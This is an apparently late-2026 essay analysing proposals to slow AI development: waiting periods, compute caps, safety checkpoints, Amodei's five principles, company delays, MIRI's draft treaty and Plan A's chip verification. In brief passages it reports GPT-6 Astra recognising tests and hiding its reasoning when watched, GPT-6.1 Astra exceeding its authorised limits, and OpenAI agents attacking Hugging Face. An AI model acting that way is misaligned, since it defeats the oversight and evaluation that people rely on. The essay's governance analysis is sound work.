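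Future generations would gain from waiting longer still. If the aim is to maximize humanity's chance of survival, and other dangers add a 0.1% risk each year, the same 20% risk justifies a wait of 29 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to just under 1%. Binder (2021), who also considers humanity's survival in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Both results depend on how fast safety research progresses, and nobody knows whether it could keep removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year for decades.

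Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when they can study the real system and use it to help them, and that the easy discoveries will then run out. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and pausing just before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is best to speed up before the pause.

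Bostrom and Christiano agree that time is most valuable near the end of development, but they disagree about how to secure it. Bostrom worries that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again, while Christiano worries that companies won't be able to stop when it matters. Bostrom acknowledges that any company's lead is only a few months at present, which leaves a leader little time to pause alone. His plan needs a way to pause development that doesn't yet exist, so it is hard to see why governments and companies should hurry towards AGI before they have built one.

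The best timing also differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch, and that a policy that prioritized them would shorten the delay. But not every older person wants to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

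The case for hurrying would be much weaker if people found a treatment for ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a world where people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then be no more deadly than waiting less than ten years is today.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

People also hope that AI will make them richer. The economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk of extinction they should accept for faster growth. In his 2024 model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how many years to run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

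Suppose AI raises everyone's income by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and people value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year. Running AI for another year adds 10% of a year's spending to every later year, while the 1% chance of extinction is as bad as losing 6% from each of them, so it makes sense to continue. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them compared with staying alive. They should stop once they value a year of life at ten times a year's spending.

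How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as they get richer. If each doubling of income improves their lives as much as the last one did, they should run AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling does only half as much good as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4%.

Bostrom reports that Jones's answer is also highly sensitive to this assumption. He adds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers death rates. As people get more of each, extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra spending does, so the hope of curing diseases is a much stronger reason to hurry than that of getting rich, at least for people who already live comfortably.

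Jones's model assumes a constant yearly risk, so the only way to avoid it is to stop using AI. If most of the danger comes when someone first builds superintelligence, and research can reduce it beforehand, waiting is worth more than his model implies. However, Bostrom cites a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth could make humanity safer in the long run. In his account, people can already build weapons that might end civilisation but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use, and growth would shorten this dangerous period. That argument works better for nuclear or biological weapons than for superintelligence, because faster growth in AI could bring the danger sooner.

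### Objections to slowing down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists many reasons people gave her for not trying to slow AI down. Some said regulators wouldn't understand the technology, or advocates would have to convince an impossible number of people. Others said a slowdown would only let everyone live a few years longer.

Grace replies that people often hold back valuable technologies. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement to avoid it. The vaccine example also shows how much harm caution can do. Neither technology offered any country the prospect of power over all the others, so they are weaker evidence about whether countries would hold back superintelligence.

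Grace also suspects that people treat any temporary slowdown as worthless. By the break-even calculation, even a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, because it saves 82 million lives on average and loses at most 60 million.

Another objection on Grace's list is that the most careful companies and countries would slow down while reckless ones carried on. Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit that democracies could lose their lead in a slowdown. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. If the leader stopped, a rival with a tenth of its compute could catch up at that rate in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Genewein's range, the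 first rival would need about 15 months.

Progress might slow during a pause, because researchers would have less money and fewer chips for experiments. But these figures suggest that one country can't safely pause alone for long, and that even a joint pause would have to deal with secret projects.

Critics also fear a "hardware overhang", a stockpile of chips that builds up during a pause. Suppose the number of AI chips doubles every year and governments forbid larger training runs for three years. When they lift the ban, a company could immediately train a model with eight times as much compute as before. People would have had no chance to get used to the models in between or learn from their failures.

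*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that steady growth in computing power doesn't guarantee gradual change. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but quick by the standards of evolution. This is a good reply to the claim that racing ahead will keep progress smooth, but it doesn't show that a stockpile of computing power is harmless.

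Evidence from other technologies is mixed on whether growth speeds up after limits end. Treaties limited warships between the world wars. Tonnage figures discussed in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* seem to show unusually fast growth afterwards for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for those of the other great powers.

A limit on compute could also encourage developers to find more efficient methods, which they could combine with larger computers once the limit ended. The essay *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this is doubtful because companies already have good reasons to improve their algorithms, but one of its readers considers it reasonably likely.

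Governments can reduce the danger by also limiting chip production during a pause, or by letting training runs grow in steps when it ends. Carlsmith similarly recommends rules that continue to apply at each new level of AI, instead of one pause followed by unrestricted development. The objection is much stronger if the pause ends because an agreement collapses, since nobody would then control the pace. A pause that is likely to collapse could therefore be worse than a modest slowdown that lasts.

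A halt would also stop researchers from learning from more advanced models. Amodei raised a version of this objection to the pause proposed in 2023, comparing alignment research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models offer plenty to study. The Hugging Face incident supports his view, since METR's questions about its cause are still open.

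Researchers would eventually learn less and less from the same models, which is a reason not to stop for decades. It is a much weaker reason not to slow down for a few years, particularly if researchers can keep experimenting on the models they have.

### A year or two, or many years

Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), replies that making the risk very small will take many years. He doesn't think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

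They may differ partly in their targets, since cutting the risk from 20% to 5% would be a great reduction but wouldn't make it very small. They also seem to disagree about how fast research can reduce the risk. Suppose it starts at 20%. If research halves it every year, it will be 5% after two years and below 1% after four and a half. If research removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it will still be about 16% after two years and won't reach 1% for about 28 years.

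AI might make the faster rate possible by doing far more research each year, but finding hidden failures could still be slow. Nobody has measured how fast the overall risk is falling, so it seems too early to be confident in either estimate.

Lifland thinks the long slowdown he wants probably requires an international agreement, because the United States isn't many years ahead of China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing the race. Amodei's delay of a year or two might be achievable without China's agreement, though it would still use up much of any lead the United States has.

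Carlsmith suggests a delay of at least a few years, and perhaps considerably more. He expects the first years to be the most valuable for alignment research, and doubts that countries could sustain a pause for decades. He thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. Bostrom worries that a pause could become permanent by accident, in the way that a swimmer who dreads cold water keeps putting off getting in.

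A government could use test results instead of a fixed date to decide how long to delay. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers launch soon if a system keeps passing safety tests and wait if it keeps failing. But the tests he imagines are so weak that a system with a 20% chance of causing extinction would pass four times out of five. Developers would need many good results before they could trust a system, and repeating a test wouldn't help if the system had learned to recognise it.

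## Slowing development within companies and one country

A company or a national government can slow AI development without waiting for a treaty, but it has to choose what to limit. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" would involve, so opponents attack things supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive. Several concrete proposals existed by December 2026. Some limit what goes into AI research, such as computing power or help from the newest models. Others let research continue until a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, and then require evidence that it is safe.

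### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit models. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
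3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency can extend the wait.
5. The government can block a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The law would set minimum requirements for the whole country, and states could set stricter ones in most areas. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

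Mowshowitz supports risk assessments but thinks an unwilling company could easily write one that met the rules and revealed little. He points out that Anthropic already has a framework for California's AI safety law and a separate policy of its own.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period stops a company from immediately using its newest model to build the next one. The delay slows recursive self-improvement and gives people time to study a model before it can influence its successor. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

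Others want developers to wait longer before using a new model for research. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests six months, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests perhaps nine. Developers would then probably release each model to the public before they could use it for research, which would give outsiders a chance to find its faults first.

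The AI Futures Project has also modelled how much a wait would delay AI progress. Lifland expects that a 60 to 90 day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These figures are the medians of wide ranges, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. He also makes the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities.

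Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day wait would provide only a few months of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to have for alignment research.

A waiting period slows research more when AI is improving quickly. If the help that AI gives researchers doubled every year, a 90-day-old model would give about 84% as much help as the newest one. If it doubled every three months, the older model would give only half as much. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept a waiting period fairly easily, because it would slow research only a little if they are right.

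Anthropic is testing a self-imposed 14-day wait before it uses a new model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable. During the wait, it can use the model for alignment, security and other safety work. The boundary between capability research and safety work isn't always clear. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also a better research assistant.

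A company could also use unmonitored computers to break the rule. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a waiting period needs audited records of how companies use their compute.

### Caps on research compute

Governments could instead limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% to serve customers. If a cap cut research's share to about 20%, the company could use 51% to serve customers and earn more from the models it already has.

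They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

Companies would log and classify every job on their chips, and an independent auditor would check the totals. But a company might pay another firm to generate training data, or train on its customers' conversations and count the computing as customer service. The AI Futures Project would make companies agree to do neither. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic audit wouldn't withstand serious cheating, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%.

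Safety research creates another loophole, because much of it also makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project would set aside perhaps 25% of compute for safety research and make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company would gain little by using that compute to improve its models, because every rival could read how it had done so. But companies might keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to prevent leaks, and they would then learn less about their real systems.

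Companies could also free up compute for safety research by giving customers less. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk assumed for development at full speed. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research does at most one percentage point better. This would suit companies that don't want to slow their research, but the result depends on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured.

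Caps may also be less effective than they appear, because researchers find ways to do more with the same chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examines 36 such innovations behind two leading open models and doubts that caps would be enough on their own. But the compute needed to develop the more demanding innovations doubles each year, so caps might constrain later research more.

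*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a more hopeful result. In its model, METR's time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would make the horizon take twice as long to double. But the model rules out runaway progress through better software alone, which is one of the things advocates of caps worry about.

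A cap on the share of compute used for research also weakens as companies buy more chips. Cutting that share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of about four, but a company that doubled its computing power every year would be back to the original amount in about two years. A cap set at a fixed amount would avoid this, and Westover suggests 10% of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026.

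*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates caps about equal to waiting periods, or slightly better, and recommends using both. A cap would slow research immediately, while a waiting period would do more once AI was contributing most of the progress.

### Checkpoints that require safety evidence

Amodei thinks companies could evade limits on compute more easily than tests of how a model behaves, according to NDTV Profit. He prefers checkpoints, where a company whose model reaches a set level of capability must show that the model has particular safety properties before going further.

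OpenAI published a similar idea a few hours after his essay. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. To pass the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what a model is doing.

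OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a 25% probability has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. OpenAI's perplexity figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later stages. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

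Westover's main objection to checkpoints is that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to make disputed judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would probably carry on much as before, but with official approval.

Checkpoints may also come too late. Westover compares relying on them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver expects. Thieves can also steal a model, or the methods for building it, before its developer asks permission to release it.

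The release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, supports the worry about pressure. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A checkpoint would have stopped the release only if inconclusive evidence counted as a failure.

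Companies can also change the checkpoints they set for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without publishing all the warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had since changed how the levels worked.

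Still, checkpoints, unlike caps, can respond to particular dangers. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, a good safety regime would make the company withdraw the model, while a cap would only slow the company down. In August the AI Futures Project said its best guess at the ideal system was a limit on risk, as estimated by outside assessors.

The project gives the example of limiting each company to a 1% existential risk per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance that at least one would cause an AI takeover would be about 42%. The project considers this enormously high, but in its example full-speed development carries a 75% risk, and the United States alone can reduce that only to about 40% while staying ahead of China. The project would still rather start with caps and waiting periods, because nobody can yet measure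 the risk reliably enough to enforce such a limit.

### Evaluators inside companies

These limits mean little unless someone outside the company can check that it follows them. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have access to offices, internal systems and risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products.

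Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. Mowshowitz welcomes this but says that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators may also learn things they can't publish, as METR did at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI could do some of the auditing, since the company could erase the AI's memory afterwards.

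Evaluators can report that a company has broken a promise, but they can't make it stop.

### Government power to block models

Amodei wants the government to be able to block models through a clear procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects many problems but agrees, because he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could shut it down. The investor David Sacks calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He expects long waits for model approval and serious damage to American technology companies. Fortune (2026) replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

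One of the AI Futures Project's better arguments for caps is that officials would find them harder to abuse than rules that require judgement. If officials have to decide whether a company's safety evidence is convincing, they can approve a friend's model and reject a critic's, and bias would be very hard to prove. A 15% cap on every company leaves much less room for favouritism. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but its computing records would help investigators expose it.

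Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Le Pogam has since made much the same complaint about the leading laboratories. He says they can afford large legal teams, so they will write the rules and keep others out.

Some bills apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, although Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether this spares them. The type of rule also affects which companies it burdens. OpenAI could meet a requirement to spend 70% of its compute on customers, but a new laboratory without a product couldn't. A waiting period mostly constrains whoever has the most capable models.

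In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose preparing for a slowdown without starting one yet. They would set thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research, and push a company to move resources away from the riskiest work only if it crossed one. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks, and they want to avoid creating an agency that concentrates power in a few companies.

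Westover doubts that a promise to slow down later would leave enough time to coordinate. The AI Futures Project would impose strict limits no later than the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would do much good today.

### What companies did in 2026

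OpenAI slowed development several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra six days later.

In September, to work on safety and security, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". It then shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

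OpenAI's rivals kept releasing new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

Anthropic has held back at times too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Anthropic withheld Mythos from release between February and June, which Amodei says probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. In the autumn, the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Amodei wrote in his essay that no incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks and continue if safety and security weren't good enough by January.

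Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal security flaws.

Lifland estimates from his model that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Anthropic might lose much of its lead in six weeks, but its researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait.

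The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't verify the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when it is ready.

These companies evidently give up some time and money for safety. But they chose when to stop and when to restart, and they could expect their rivals to use the time. Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

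It's less clear how much investors punish restraint. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

### The White House Accord and Congress

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) says it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Altman says the companies also agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast a company can develop AI.

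By early December, Congress hadn't passed the kind of law Amodei wants. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban the construction of new AI computing capacity in the United States, as well as related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. The bill would eventually limit companies' compute, but they could still use all their existing chips for research.

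The Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

Wiblin therefore suggests starting with measures that both parties support, such as making companies protect their models from theft before they train stronger ones. He sees signs that incident reporting to Congress and whistleblower protections could also get enough votes. He adds that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

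### Losing ground to China

Trump answered Amodei's first call for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

If the United States slowed down, though, China might slow down too, because its progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones and copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't do this. It concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited compute or automated research. If American companies only held finished models back for longer, the gap might not shrink at all.

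The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. The few months' delay from a waiting period would fit within that lead, but a cap that delayed American AI by a year could use up most of it.

Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already taking models from American companies. If so, those companies might end up further ahead if they slowed down while they improved their security. Even then, the AI Futures Project expects the United States to gain at most a year or so by acting alone, whereas an agreement with China could gain years or even decades.

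## International agreements to slow or halt development

If the United States slowed down alone, it could probably delay superintelligence by only a year or so before China caught up, so people who want a longer delay usually want a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, has drafted one that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China keep developing AI, but slowly, and each can see what the other is doing.

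### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Its members would limit how much compute anyone can use to train a model:

- Below 10²² FLOP (a 1 followed by 22 zeros), anyone can train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers have to submit their code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the training in writing.
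- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody can train a model, though the coalition can make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

The upper limit on training compute is below what leading developers already used in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but could only train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They therefore chose a low compute limit, which also leaves some margin in case training methods improve.

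Countries would have 120 days to move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared buildings that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take around a week to perform 10²² operations. Someone could still break the rules with a cluster that size, but reaching 10²⁴ operations would take about two years.

The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could keep track of it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Developers who need approval for their training could use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors found a new method in the code, that would be evidence of banned research.

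Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk a lot, but they want a treaty that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Leaders could end it early if alignment turned out to be easy. They also doubt that AI will solve alignment quickly, because AI that is weak enough to be safe might not be able to solve it, and AI that is strong enough might already be misaligned.

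The halt could end once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse, and might want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. These conditions are clearer than the "broad scientific consensus" in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, but people could still argue for years about whether they had been met.

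No government is ready to sign the full treaty, so Scher and colleagues suggest that countries start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the stricter rules later. But they drafted the treaty on the assumption that countries would stop before anyone had trained a model that can do much of AI research. If countries wait longer than that, limits on training wouldn't be enough, because the owner of such a model could use it to find better algorithms. Governments would also have to control how people use models, which requires more intrusive inspections. AI companies report that AI already does a good deal of their research, so a treaty signed now would probably need some of those controls from the start.

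### Plan A

In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that countries first declare their computing power and stop training new models while they negotiate. Development then resumes under shared rules. In the mid-2030s, countries pause again, this time with AI that is better than the top human experts, and use it for alignment research.

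In an interview described by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives the plan's four principles: countries should buy time, make AI research almost completely public, spread AI widely and keep the progress reversible. Publishing the research would help safety researchers and let outsiders see what values a company trains into its models. It would also help other companies and countries catch up, so no small group would have a large lead.

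Countries would use tradable permits for compute to limit their economies to doubling at most once a year, which most people wouldn't experience as a slowdown. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would have jobs, and the rest would live on a dividend paid to every citizen.

The pause could continue indefinitely if nobody solved alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it in a decade on their own. He thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each as good as a human expert but 100 times faster, could plausibly do it in a few years. He and MIRI disagree mainly about this, because MIRI doubts that anyone could be confident the AI researchers were honest. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if countries adopted Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

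| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No new models above 10²⁴ FLOP, with some exceptions | A temporary stop, then slow progress and a pause at expert level |
| Research | A ban on work that makes general AI more capable | Companies publish almost everything |
| Computing power | Countries keep existing chips under inspection | Continues to grow under a cap |
| Who regulates | A council on which the United States and China each have a veto | Each country regulates its own companies, and others check |
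| Superintelligence | Only once it is safe, possibly after decades | 2040, if researchers have solved alignment |

### Better algorithms and banned research

A fixed limit on compute becomes weaker as researchers find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, someone could use 10²² FLOP, without anyone's permission, to train a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. To prevent this, governments would have to cut their limits by two thirds every year, and they would eventually have to inspect home computers.

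Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is close to two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make a treaty's limits far too high before anyone could lower them.

A research ban could help a lot even if some people broke it. If the ban slowed yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, the four years in this example would become more than 17. That's a good argument for a ban if the halt has to last for decades.

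It is hard to ban only the dangerous research. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude software such as spellcheckers. They want to allow narrow AI, and they point out that governments already restrict the publication of nuclear research. But dangerous AI research is harder to separate from the rest, because a better training method might come from someone working on medical images or on alignment.

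Open research under Plan A could help people who want to cheat. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted to limit advanced AI knowledge to vetted researchers, with criminal penalties for sharing it. A member of the project was open to stricter rules with enough political support, but worried that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

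Another reader pointed out that secrecy wouldn't solve the problem either. If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn about the efficient algorithm and could secretly run it. Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, but if those measures failed badly, inspecting data centres wouldn't be enough to make either plan work.

### What inspectors could see

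Countries would start by counting AI chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and most production is in Taiwan, so inspectors could record new chips at the factory and track them to their buyers. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors visit its nuclear sites, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

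Chips that companies have already sold would be harder to find, but governments could look for them using sales records, whistleblowers, satellite images and data on electricity use. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is difficult to hide because it needs more than 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. A small cluster would be easier to hide, since sixteen H100s need only about as much power as three electric cars charging at home.

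Inspectors would then need to track the chips. Under MIRI's draft, each country would update its list of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors confirmed they were destroyed, because otherwise a country could hide working chips by claiming they had failed.

The next step is to check what the chips are doing, because a data centre can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Training requires chips to exchange far more data, so one way to prevent it is to limit the connections between them. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do more of the checking.

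Plan A relies on similar devices. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says developing the technology would take one to two years. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that the technology would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. These sums are small compared with what companies spend on AI, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

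### What could stay hidden

A country that wanted to hide 10,000 H100s in groups small enough to avoid MIRI's rules would need 625 sites. It would also have to connect them, which is itself against the rules, and slow connections would make training much less efficient. A few larger secret sites would be more practical, but easier for spies and informants to find.

Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips. If a secret project had all the untracked chips and used the same methods, it would need about five and a half years to do what the tracked chips could do in a month. This is why Kokotajlo thinks a secret project couldn't keep up with the public ones.

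However, Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. If the world's computing power grew tenfold under Plan A and 1.5% of it was still hidden, a secret project could have 15% of today's computing power. It would be far behind the public projects, but it might have enough to build something dangerous, especially if those projects had published their methods.

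New algorithms are the hardest thing to inspect for, because a researcher can work them out on paper and test them on a few legal chips. Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers would discourage this but couldn't rule it out. Plan A also assumes that it would take anyone about ten years to build up computing power that others can't track, so its method of verification may not work for much longer than the slowdown lasts.

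Even good inspections leave room for argument. If a country's list is missing 3,000 chips, someone has to decide whether this is a clerical error or a secret project. A government that already distrusts the other side will probably assume the worst, while one that wants to save the treaty may accept a bad excuse.

### Enforcement and the power of the enforcers

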